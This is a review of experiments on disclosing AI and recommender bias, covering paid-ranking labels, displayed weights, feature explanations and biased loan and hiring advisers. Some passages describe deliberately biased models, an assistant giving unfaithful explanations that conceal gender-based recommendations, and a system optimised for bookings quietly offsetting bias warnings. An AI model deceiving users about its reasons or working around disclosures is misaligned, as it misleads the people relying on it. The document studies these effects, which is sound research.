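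Even so, the warning removed only part of the harm. In a third experiment with 243 people, those who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Commercial bias differs from a faulty diagnosis because someone gains when the user follows the advice. Telling the user about the bias can change the adviser's behavior as well as the user's.

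*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) demonstrated this. People estimated the value of jars of coins seen from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. In one condition, the estimators learned of this conflict of interest.

The advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they made worse estimates than people who did not know about the conflict. The advisers also earned more.

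Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $23, and the listener takes off $1 and guesses $22. Once the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $27. The listener is now more sceptical and takes off $3, but her guess of $24 is further from the truth.

Two common explanations for the advisers' behaviour are that they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or that they may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has had fair warning. Listeners discount too little partly because they start from the suggested figure and adjust, and because they usually don't know how large the exaggeration is, even if they know its direction.

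In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found further evidence of these effects. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. However, disclosure did no harm in a 2013 experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*.

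Listeners' difficulty in correcting for a known bias should carry over to software. A renter who learns that a site favours landlords who pay commission has the same trouble judging how far to move their flats down the list. Users should feel less social pressure to follow a ranked list, since they don't worry about offending it, though a friendly chatbot might restore some of that pressure.

The adviser's reaction to disclosure applies less directly to a recommender. A recommender with fixed weights doesn't exaggerate more because the site has added a message above the results, and it can't feel licensed to mislead anyone. But if the message leads users to avoid flats that pay commission, the company that runs the recommender can increase the weight on commission until those flats are prominent enough for bookings to recover. If the company trains the system to maximise bookings, this could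 happen without anyone deciding to do it.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) formally models a similar response. An adviser who knows that the client may also consult a personal AI shifts his recommendation in the opposite direction to the AI's. The shift grows with the probability that the client consults the AI and with the client's relative trust in it. If a bias message works like the AI's advice, the model implies that a company has the most reason to counteract the messages that users read and believe. An experiment with a fixed recommender would not capture the company's reaction, so it could overstate how much the message would help on a real site.

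In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), Farmer and Harding found that explicit signals of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to products recommended by a human. Willingness to pay less for everything the AI recommends is a sign of general suspicion, which would hurt users whenever the AI was right. The warning and labels in the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues had no clear effect on choices.

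Some people who know that a recommender is biased don't discount its advice at all. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), one participant who had learned that the AI was biased wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### Labels for paid rankings

Hotels can pay a booking site to move them up its search results, and a 2019 EU directive requires online marketplaces to disclose such payments. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Clear and intuitive disclosures benefit consumers on online marketplaces* (2022) reports an experiment on how to disclose them. Just over 1,000 Danish adults looked at imitations of four hotel booking sites and chose one hotel to book on each. Every site listed 12 hotels. Three had paid for a temporary boost (the "paid ads"), and three had agreed to pay a higher commission for more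 visibility (the "paid partnerships").

The control version followed the sites' usual practice, with an inconspicuous "Sponsored ad" label on the ads, no label on the partnerships, and a general statement above the results that payments affected the ranking. A second version put a larger ad label beside the hotel's name and marked partnerships with a blue icon, which the general statement explained. A third put a yellow "Paid ranking" label on all six hotels. Both new versions also made the general statement clearer and more prominent.

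| | Usual practice | Clear ad label, icon for partnerships | "Paid ranking" label on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they had seen paid results | 25% | 65% | 71% |
| Noticed and understood the general statement | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Identified all three paid ads | 36% | 59% | 60% |
| Identified all three paid partnerships | 3% | 9% | 60% |

The general statement comes closest here to telling users that the recommender as a whole is biased, but at most 13% of participants took it in, even when it had a coloured background. An icon whose meaning depended on the statement also failed. Words next to the hotel's name worked far better. If a housing site explains its priorities in a line above the results, most renters will therefore probably miss it.

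However, the labels made no visible difference to what people booked. In every version, with or without labels, participants chose paid ads 23–25% of the time and partnerships 35–38% of the time. Each type made up a quarter of the list, so participants chose ads about as often as they would have at random, and partnerships considerably more often. The bookings were imaginary, and the Authority warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

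The near-tripling of awareness is a good result for label design, but it doesn't show that the labels improved calibration. Every participant had seen paid results, so "yes" was always the right answer. In signal detection terms, the experiment measured hits on this question but could not measure false alarms. Someone who assumes that all booking sites take money for position would have answered correctly without reading the labels.

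Asking participants to pick out individual paid hotels gives better evidence because the list also included unpaid ones. Some participants who found all the paid ads or partnerships also marked unpaid hotels, but the Authority reports that excluding these participants would not have changed the results much. The labels helped people tell paid hotels from unpaid ones.

A paid hotel can still be a good choice. The Authority didn't know which hotel suited each participant best, so it couldn't tell whether ignoring the labels left anyone worse off.

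### When disclosure makes products more attractive

The European Commission ran experiments on similar questions for its *Behavioural study on transparency in online platforms* (2018), which reports that telling consumers a ranking is based on a criterion such as popularity makes them 115% more likely to select a product. The Commission concludes that transparency is clearly in consumers' interest and that platforms could benefit too.

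*The impact of online platform transparency of information on consumers' choices* (Veltri, Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues, 2020) reports that the study had 4,800 participants, 1,200 each in Germany, Poland, Spain and the UK. They were divided between three experiments, with 1,600 in the one on rankings. Each of them made ten choices between two restaurants. The restaurants differed in their position on the screen, in how prominent the information about the ranking was, and in whether the order was described as alphabetical, described as reflecting popularity, or not explained.

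The 115% figure is an increase in odds, although both publications describe it as a change in probability. If someone would otherwise be equally likely to pick either restaurant, multiplying the odds by 2.15 raises the chance of picking the "popular" one from 50% to about 68%. By the same calculation, moving a restaurant from third place to first raises its chance to about 60%.

The result for the alphabetical ranking casts doubt on the Commission's interpretation. Telling people that a restaurant was ranked by popularity made them more likely to choose it, but telling them that the order was alphabetical, which was just as transparent, had no effect on their choices. Participants apparently responded to the news that a restaurant was popular, and Veltri and colleagues suggest that they took popularity as a sign of quality.

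In the experiment on mobile phones, people also responded to whether the disclosure was reassuring. Participants were less likely to choose a phone when they learned only that a third party was selling it. If they also learned that this seller's status gave them consumer rights, their odds of choosing the phone were almost 50% higher than with no information.

These results don't show calibrated reliance, because there was no right choice of restaurant for a given participant, so an increase in selection could be good or bad. No participant was told that a ranking served the platform's interests, either. A site could use the finding to sell more by announcing that its ranking reflects popularity without disclosing that commission also counts towards the score.

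The survey results are also weaker than the Commission's summary implies. The summary states that 70% of the consumers surveyed found the information about ranking criteria important and felt more confident because of it. Veltri and colleagues report 70% or more only for participants who correctly recalled the information they had seen. These participants were roughly a third of the sample, since about two-thirds said they remembered the information and about half of those picked the right description from a list.

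Before the experiments, the researchers watched 40 people use online platforms while thinking aloud. Most assumed that search results appeared in order of popularity and saw some manipulation of the order as normal business practice. People with that attitude could understand a "Paid ranking" label and still see no reason to book a different hotel.

### Disclosing limitations and hidden defects

Two experiments published in 2026 examine what happens when people learn about an AI's weaknesses before relying on it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated how much they trusted each assessment and estimated its accuracy.

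The researchers varied the introduction across five groups. One group saw no examples of the AI's assessments. Three groups saw two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

The researchers compared participants' ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. On three of them, the gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the group told about the limitation and the group that saw no examples. Ventura and colleagues treat this as partial support for their prediction that exposing limitations improves calibration. But the group told about the limitation also saw examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw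 the same kind of examples without the message, and the researchers found no significant difference between those two groups.

How well participants' trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance depended much more on which set of cases they saw than on the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation, and the introduction explained about another 3%. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants also gave nearly the same answers about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so they may not have distinguished between them. They only gave ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on the AI's advice.

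In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) measured the choices participants made in three tasks over ten rounds. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were "lemons", an economist's term for products with defects that buyers can't see. The researchers varied the number of lemons and what participants could learn about each system. Some participants learned nothing, and others saw its accuracy score. A further group, who faced the largest share of lemons, also saw a data quality score, which indicated how well the system would cope with new cases.

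Without any information, people delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. With accuracy scores, they avoided lemons much more often and made better decisions. The benefit was large enough to make up for a doubling in the number of lemons, although it shrank when lemons were most common. Participants relied on AI as often overall but chose better systems, an improvement that a simple warning often fails to produce.

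These disclosures were scores for how good each system was, and they gave participants a way to compare the systems. They were not worded messages, and they did not cover whose priorities each system followed. A statement that a housing site favours low prices applies equally to every flat on the page, so a renter can use it to choose between flats only if she also works out which ones have benefited. The "Paid ranking" labels showed hotel guests which hotels had benefited, but only from payment.

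Participants who saw both scores had complete and accurate information about which systems were good. They avoided the low-quality systems but still delegated too little. They handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than if they had delegated every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may explain some of this reluctance.

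## Showing users the exact weights

If a housing site displays "price 70%, commute 30%", a renter learns how strongly the site favors low prices. Many users ask for such numbers, but using them takes a lot of work.

### What a renter has to do with a weight

She needs to know each attribute's scale to interpret its weight. Listings give rent in euros and commutes in minutes, but the weights apply to ratings out of 10. Suppose the site rates a rent of €600 as 10 and subtracts one point for every extra €100. It rates a commute of zero minutes as 10 and subtracts one point for every 10 minutes. Flat A, the cheap and distant one, costs €700 and is 70 minutes from work. Flat B costs €1,100 and is 20 minutes away.

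Another site might take off one point for every €200, perhaps because it lists more expensive flats. It could display exactly the same weights and recommend the other flat:

| | One point per €100 of rent | One point per €200 of rent |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A's score | 7.20 | 7.55 |
| Flat B's score | 5.90 | 7.65 |
| Extra commute that €100 off the rent makes up for | 23 minutes | 12 minutes |

If a site adjusts its scale to the flats in each search, "price 70%" will mean something different every time.

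A renter who knows the scale then has to convert the facts into ratings, multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results. That takes four multiplications for two flats with two attributes each, and forty for five flats with eight. She also has to compare the totals, since she can't interpret flat A's 7.2 without knowing that flat B got 5.9. She can't calculate a total for a flat that the site left out.

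Finally, she has to put numbers on her own priorities, on the same scale, and repeat the calculation.

When both flats are on the screen, she can decide whether saving €400 a month is worth an extra 50 minutes of travel without knowing the weights. The weights are more useful for guessing about flats she can't see. A price weight of 70% suggests that the site may have left out more expensive flats near her office.

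### Apartment prices with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see its weights. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. Some of them worked without a model. The rest all saw the same predicted prices, but the researchers varied how they presented the model. Some participants saw its coefficients, which are weights expressed in dollars, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either all eight facts or just two of them, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The two-fact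 version was:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The coefficients are in dollars, so participants didn't have to guess their scale. But the size of a coefficient can still mislead people about how much an attribute matters. In a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the floor area adds $925,000 and the bathroom adds $350,000, even though the coefficients are $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

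Participants practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. They then judged twelve more without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

Participants who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, behind even those who saw none. One possible reason is that the longer formula had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, to allow for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake.

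Understanding the formula better did not make people follow it more closely when they should have. The first ten apartments were ordinary ones, and participants would have estimated their prices more accurately by copying the model. But the estimates of participants who saw the two-fact formula differed from its predictions about as much as the estimates of those who had the eight-fact model with its coefficients hidden, even though the first group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but seeing the coefficients did not improve accuracy further, and those who saw all eight were less accurate than the other groups with a model.

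The last two apartments tested whether people could correct a large error. The researchers invented the twelfth, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The bathrooms add $1.05 million to the predicted price of a one-bedroom home, so readers of the formula can see why the prediction is too high. Yet participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to that prediction than those who didn't. The eleventh apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-fact model priced it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. Participants who saw the coefficients made larger errors on this apartment too, although their estimates were not detectably closer to the model's predictions, or further from them, than other participants' estimates were.

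A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to match those in the rest of the US, produced similar results. The results changed in the third, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between it and the person's first estimate. People moved about as far with the visible two-fact formula as with the hidden eight-fact one. This time, those who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's errors.

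### Why visible coefficients made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients overloaded participants with information and distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. People who had already estimated the price themselves would have noticed the layout before any coefficients appeared. In the fourth experiment, 800 people judged apartments with the two-fact model, and half of them saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. With the message, participants in general corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients made no detectable difference.

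This result fits the overload account but doesn't establish it. The message told participants exactly what to notice, so it could have closed the gap whatever the cause. The formula also had only three numbers, which is not much information.

Another possibility is that a formula makes a prediction look justified. A participant who has read several times that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may come to treat this as a fact about the market. A pilot for the third experiment offers some support. Participants who had seen the two-fact formula with earlier apartments gave estimates for new ones that were unusually close to the model's predictions, before seeing those predictions. They had apparently learned the coefficients and started to use them. The researchers call this a potential benefit of simple models, and for pricing apartments it may be. But a renter who picked up a site's weights in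 the same way would lose her own standard for judging its recommendations.

The task differs from choosing a flat in an important way: every real apartment had a true price, and participants had only a rough sense of the market, with no weights of their own to compare with the model's. A renter who sees "price 70%" may react faster because she already knows that she cares more about her commute. None of the four experiments tested whether displaying weights helps people notice such a mismatch. They show that people can see a short, accurate formula and still miss what it implies for a particular apartment.

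The researchers suggest that decision aids should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own judgement first, and hide the formula until users request it. A housing site could flag, for example, that its top-ranked flat has a much longer commute than most listings.

### Weights or examples

Examples could spare users the arithmetic. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, compare two ways to explain a robot's reward function, which scores what the robot does. They consider linear functions, which are weighted sums like the recommender's. A designer can show people the features and weights, or examples of the robot's behaviour, such as the routes the function scores highest and lowest.

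Sanneman and Shah see three problems with showing the whole function. People may not be able to think about so many features at once, and some features may mean nothing to them. Even if they understand every weight, they may still be unable to work out what the robot should do. Showing only the most important weights, or merging several features into one broader concept, would help with the first two problems but not necessarily with the third.

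They propose an experiment but report no results. Its four settings range from a simple grid to a task in which people must also monitor a second robot. They expect weights to work better when the features are few and clear, and examples to work better in complex settings. To measure understanding, they would ask people which features matter and how much, and also ask them to pick or demonstrate the best behaviour. Using both kinds of test is sensible, because a renter could recite the weights "70% and 30%" and still fail to predict which flat the system will rank first.

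A housing site might show, as examples, the listings it ranks highest and lowest in a sample, with their rents and commutes. A renter who saw flats an hour away at the top and flats near her office at the bottom would understand the trade-off in euros and minutes, without any ratings out of 10.

But better understanding may not lead to better choices. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared explanations that highlight important features, explanations that show similar cases, and both together. None of these led the 274 participants to rely on the AI more appropriately than advice alone did. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on incorrect advice. This is only a warning about Sanneman and Shah's approach, because the examples they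 have in mind reveal a system's priorities rather than show similar cases.

Casolin and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. Participants in that study often said feature-based explanations were easier to use, but they made more accurate decisions with examples. People's preference for one kind of explanation is therefore weak evidence that it will help them.

### Charts of what drove one recommendation

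Most experiments on explanations and reliance have tested feature importance, a local explanation that gives each attribute's contribution to a single output. A feature-importance chart for flat A would have a long bar for price and a short one for commute, so the user would have less multiplication to do.

The experiment that introduced the two reliance measures (Schemmer et al., 2023) also tested explanations of this kind. Casolin and colleagues report that people with feature-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than people with advice alone, but were not significantly better at keeping a correct first choice when the advice was wrong. The explanations helped with under-reliance but had no clear effect on over-reliance, which is what a renter worried about a biased site needs help with.

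Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, tested bar charts. Their 283 participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first prediction from data such as grades and tuition debts, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. One group saw no explanation. The others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

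Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Relative AI reliance was therefore 0.48, and relative self-reliance was 0.66.

People who saw bar charts or texts were more likely to switch than people who saw no explanation. Spillner and colleagues estimate that the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with texts, but the plausible range for bar charts is wide, from 1.2 to 20.7. The format may not account for the whole difference, because the bar chart and text groups also took part in a later round of the study and used a different AI from the other two groups.

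The researchers also broke down the switching rates by format and by whether participants had used AI before:

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Newcomers to AI found the texts persuasive whether or not the AI was right. Experienced users who saw bar charts switched to wrong suggestions slightly more often than to right ones. The researchers did not test these differences statistically and some groups were small, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that no format clearly helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

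Many participants hardly read the explanations. In the later round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown it did not follow it. The instruction came with an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

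This habit makes weight displays less useful. A biased housing site will often recommend a flat that looks good, and a renter who has no objection to it probably won't study the weights behind it.

### Advice split into its parts

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested another way of explaining a recommendation. An AI used photographs and technical specifications to judge whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high. Some of the 240 participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

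The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. The AI was therefore no more likely to be right when they agreed.

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cars, overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| All cars, separate verdicts too | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate verdicts agreed but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
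| Separate verdicts agreed and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the separate verdicts made people accept more advice of both kinds. Nearly all of the increase came from cars on which the verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. When the verdicts disagreed, people acted as if they hadn't seen the disagreement, although it was a possible reason to look harder at the car.

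The proportion of correct decisions rose by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People followed right advice 4.9 points more often but overrode wrong advice 6.1 points less often, so even this small gain depended on the AI usually being right. If those changes stayed the same, the gain would disappear with an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time. A recommender whose weights differ a lot from the user's could easily be that inaccurate for her.

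The researchers suggest that participants learned how the AI had reached its verdict but gained no new evidence about the car. Something similar could happen on a housing site that breaks flat A's score into points for price and commute. A renter might find an accurate breakdown reassuring, but it contains no information about the flats ranked lower. This is only an analogy, since the participants saw verdicts, not weights. Participants also made no choice before seeing the advice, so the results don't show how many changed their minds.

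### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The case for explanations is stronger when they make a recommendation easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task unaided, many people will accept the AI's answer. On this view, explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they saved people too little work.

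The researchers tested this idea with 731 people in five experiments. In the basic version, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Others got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

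| Maze | Comparison | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | Highlighted path or suggestion only | No clear difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Highlighted path or suggestion only | No clear difference |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Highlighted path or suggestion only | Lower with the path |
| Medium and hard | Highlighted path or written directions | Lower with the highlighted path |
| Hard | Highlighted path that turned blue after crossing a wall | 0% |
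| Hard | Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |

Written directions were no better than a bare suggestion, even though they contained the same information as the highlighted path. In the hard mazes, the highlighted path also raised the share of correct answers, so people weren't just rejecting more of the AI's suggestions. The 0% figure comes from only 15 people, but it shows how far over-reliance can fall when an explanation makes the AI's mistake obvious.

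In the last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

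Casolin and colleagues object that this work covers only over-reliance and doesn't measure what people would have chosen unaided. Without that measure, the level of over-reliance is hard to interpret. But its absence can't explain why the highlighted path made a difference in the hard mazes, because the researchers randomly assigned people to that condition.

A weight display mostly fails to meet the condition that Vasconcelos and colleagues set. A price weight of 70% doesn't prove to any renter that flat A is wrong for her, the way a line through a wall proves that a maze solution is wrong. To find out, she would have to rescore the flats with her own weights, which is the whole job of choosing between them. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit for common feature-importance methods, which give users a rough idea of what influenced an output but don't necessarily show whether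 the output is true.

An explanation could be more valuable when a renter has hundreds of listings to compare instead of two, because it could save her more effort. But the weights alone don't save that effort, since she would still have to search the listings for a flat that suits her better. An example of a flat that beat the site's top pick on both rent and commute would be easy to check.

Higher stakes might also make people work harder. Participants checked more carefully for 50 cents than for one cent, and a bad lease costs far more than 50 cents. Some renters may therefore do calculations that people in an online experiment would skip, but they would still need to know the site's scale.

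A weight display comes closest to an easy check when it includes something that should not count at all. If the site lists "landlord's commission 20%", a renter can tell without rating her own priorities that her weight on commission is zero. If the site also broke down each flat's score, she could correct for commission by subtracting it. Suppose one flat scores 7.4, including 1.6 for commission, and another scores 6.1 with nothing for commission. Subtracting the 1.6 leaves the first flat with 5.8, below the second. She would still be using the site's weights for price and commute, and trusting that the site had listed everything that counted.

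## Explanations that reveal discrimination by race or gender

A loan officer who learns that a recommender lowers women's scores can object to any weight on gender, because she thinks it should count for nothing and US law forbids lenders to consider it. A renter who sees that a housing site gives weight to commission can object in the same way.

Some people do act on that objection. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that was making real $10,000 loans. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 participants reviewed loan requests in pairs. In each pair, an AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk loan, or override it and approve both.

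Chan (2025) preregistered three explanations in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. The first vaguely described how the AI predicts risk, the second added the financial factors behind the high-risk rating, and the third also added race and gender. Participants overrode the AI more often when they saw that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. This implies that overrides rose from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three in four participants still followed the AI.

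Participants who overrode the AI seem to have objected to how it reached its predictions rather than doubted their accuracy. According to Altiorem, the effect was the same after Chan controlled for how accurate participants expected the AI to be.

### Fairness, accuracy and calibrated reliance

A renter who rejects a biased recommendation protects herself, while a loan officer who rejects one protects an applicant, possibly at the lender's expense. The loan officer's overrides can make lending fairer without making it more accurate. Even if they improve fairness or accuracy, they don't necessarily show that she knows which recommendations to reject.

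Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. The recommender advises approving 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Of the 60 women it advises rejecting, 15 would repay. One loan officer reads that the recommender marks women down, so she approves 20 of the rejected women without knowing which rejections were mistaken. On average, she will pick 5 of the 15 who would repay and 15 of the 45 who would not. Another officer identifies the 15 mistaken rejections and reverses only those.

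| | Women approved | Women's approval rate ÷ men's | Right decisions on the 60 women | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 40 | 0.67 | 45 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 45 |
| 20 overrides at random | 60 | 1.00 | 35 | 5 of 15 | 15 of 45 |
| Only the mistakes overridden | 55 | 0.92 | 60 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 45 |

The officer who guesses achieves parity, meaning equal approval rates for men and women. But she makes ten fewer right decisions than if she had followed every recommendation, and she overrides right and wrong advice at the same rate of one in three. The explanation made her decisions fairer but did not improve calibrated reliance. She may still have done the right thing, since a lender may owe women equal access to credit even if it loses some money. To find the 15 mistakes, though, she would need information about the individual women that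 the recommender had ignored or misjudged, and a statement about its weights doesn't include that.

### Gender and its proxies

Many recommenders have no access to gender or race but use them indirectly through a proxy, an attribute that correlates with the protected one, as postcode does with race. A loan officer who sees a heavy weight on postcode may see nothing wrong with it.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 350 US participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The model predicted that 40% of the women and 60% of the men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. US anti-discrimination guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

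Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The explanation was a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. After ten applicants, the researchers disclosed the model's bias, and participants judged ten more. Some of those who saw universities also learned how strongly each one was associated with women. The rest of that group learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, and the example they got was postcode as a proxy for race.

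| What the researchers added | Attribute on show | Did participants see the model as more unfair? | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gender | Yes | Fewer women approved |
| Explanation | University | No clear change | Fewer women approved |
| Disclosure of bias, no explanation | Either | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclosure of bias and of the link to gender, no explanation | University | Yes | No clear change in parity |
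| Disclosure of bias, on top of explanations | Gender | No clear change | More women approved, no clear change in parity |
| Disclosure of bias, on top of explanations | University | Yes | More women approved, better parity |

Participants could recognise discrimination from the chart when it had a bar for gender, but not when it had a bar for university. Telling people without a chart that the model was biased made no difference until they also learned which universities were women's colleges. For people with a chart, the general warning about proxies was enough, presumably because they could connect it with the bars.

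Recognising the unfairness did not lead people to correct it. Participants who saw a bar for gender rated the model as less fair but approved fewer women than participants who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the advice. A bar that points towards "late" gives a reason to reject the applicant, and someone judging one applicant at a time may act on that reason and report the unfairness only in the questionnaire.

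The same charts made decisions more accurate, but that result depends on how the researchers built the data. They took real loans and assigned genders so that three in five women repaid late, compared with two in five men. Being a woman therefore predicted late repayment in this data, and participants who rejected more women were right more often. When accuracy is measured against records like these, people score higher by repeating the discrimination in them.

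The disclosures had the opposite effect. Participants who saw gender and the charts approved more women when they learned of the bias. They wrongly rejected fewer applicants and wrongly approved more, and their overall accuracy did not clearly change. This is closer to what happens when the officer overrides at random than when the officer finds the mistakes. Participants may also have been following instructions, because they read in the disclosure that decision makers should keep the two approval rates within 80% of each other.

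### Explanations that leave gender out

A recommender can also discriminate while its explanations mention only qualifications. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked participants to act as a hiring manager and choose one candidate from each pair. Each profile had a headshot and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI assistant, then 20 alone again. Whenever a pair included a man and a woman, the assistant recommended the man to some groups of participants and the woman to others, regardless of the candidates' scores.

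Half the groups also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the recommendation. The researchers generated it by picking an attribute on which the rejected candidate had scored lower. A typical one was "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B". This explanation was unfaithful, because the assistant would have rejected candidate B for being a woman even if her Education score had been perfect.

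Only 8 of the 294 participants in the final sample reported any systematic bias. Another 51 guessed at what drove the recommendations, naming factors like education, soft skills or the candidate's position on the screen. Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations did not significantly change this rate.

The explanations did seem to affect participants' later choices. Participants who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender that the assistant had favoured, much as the diagnoses in the experiment by von Felten and colleagues drifted towards dengue. Those who had also seen explanations shifted towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people push back, perhaps because they sensed the bias without being able to name it. It's also possible that a sentence about what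 the rejected candidate lacked made participants look at that candidate more carefully. The analysis covers just 130 people in four groups, because the researchers used only pairs with equal total scores, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A shift towards the opposite gender is not obviously fairer. There is also no right choice between equally qualified candidates, so the result has no bearing on accuracy or calibrated reliance.

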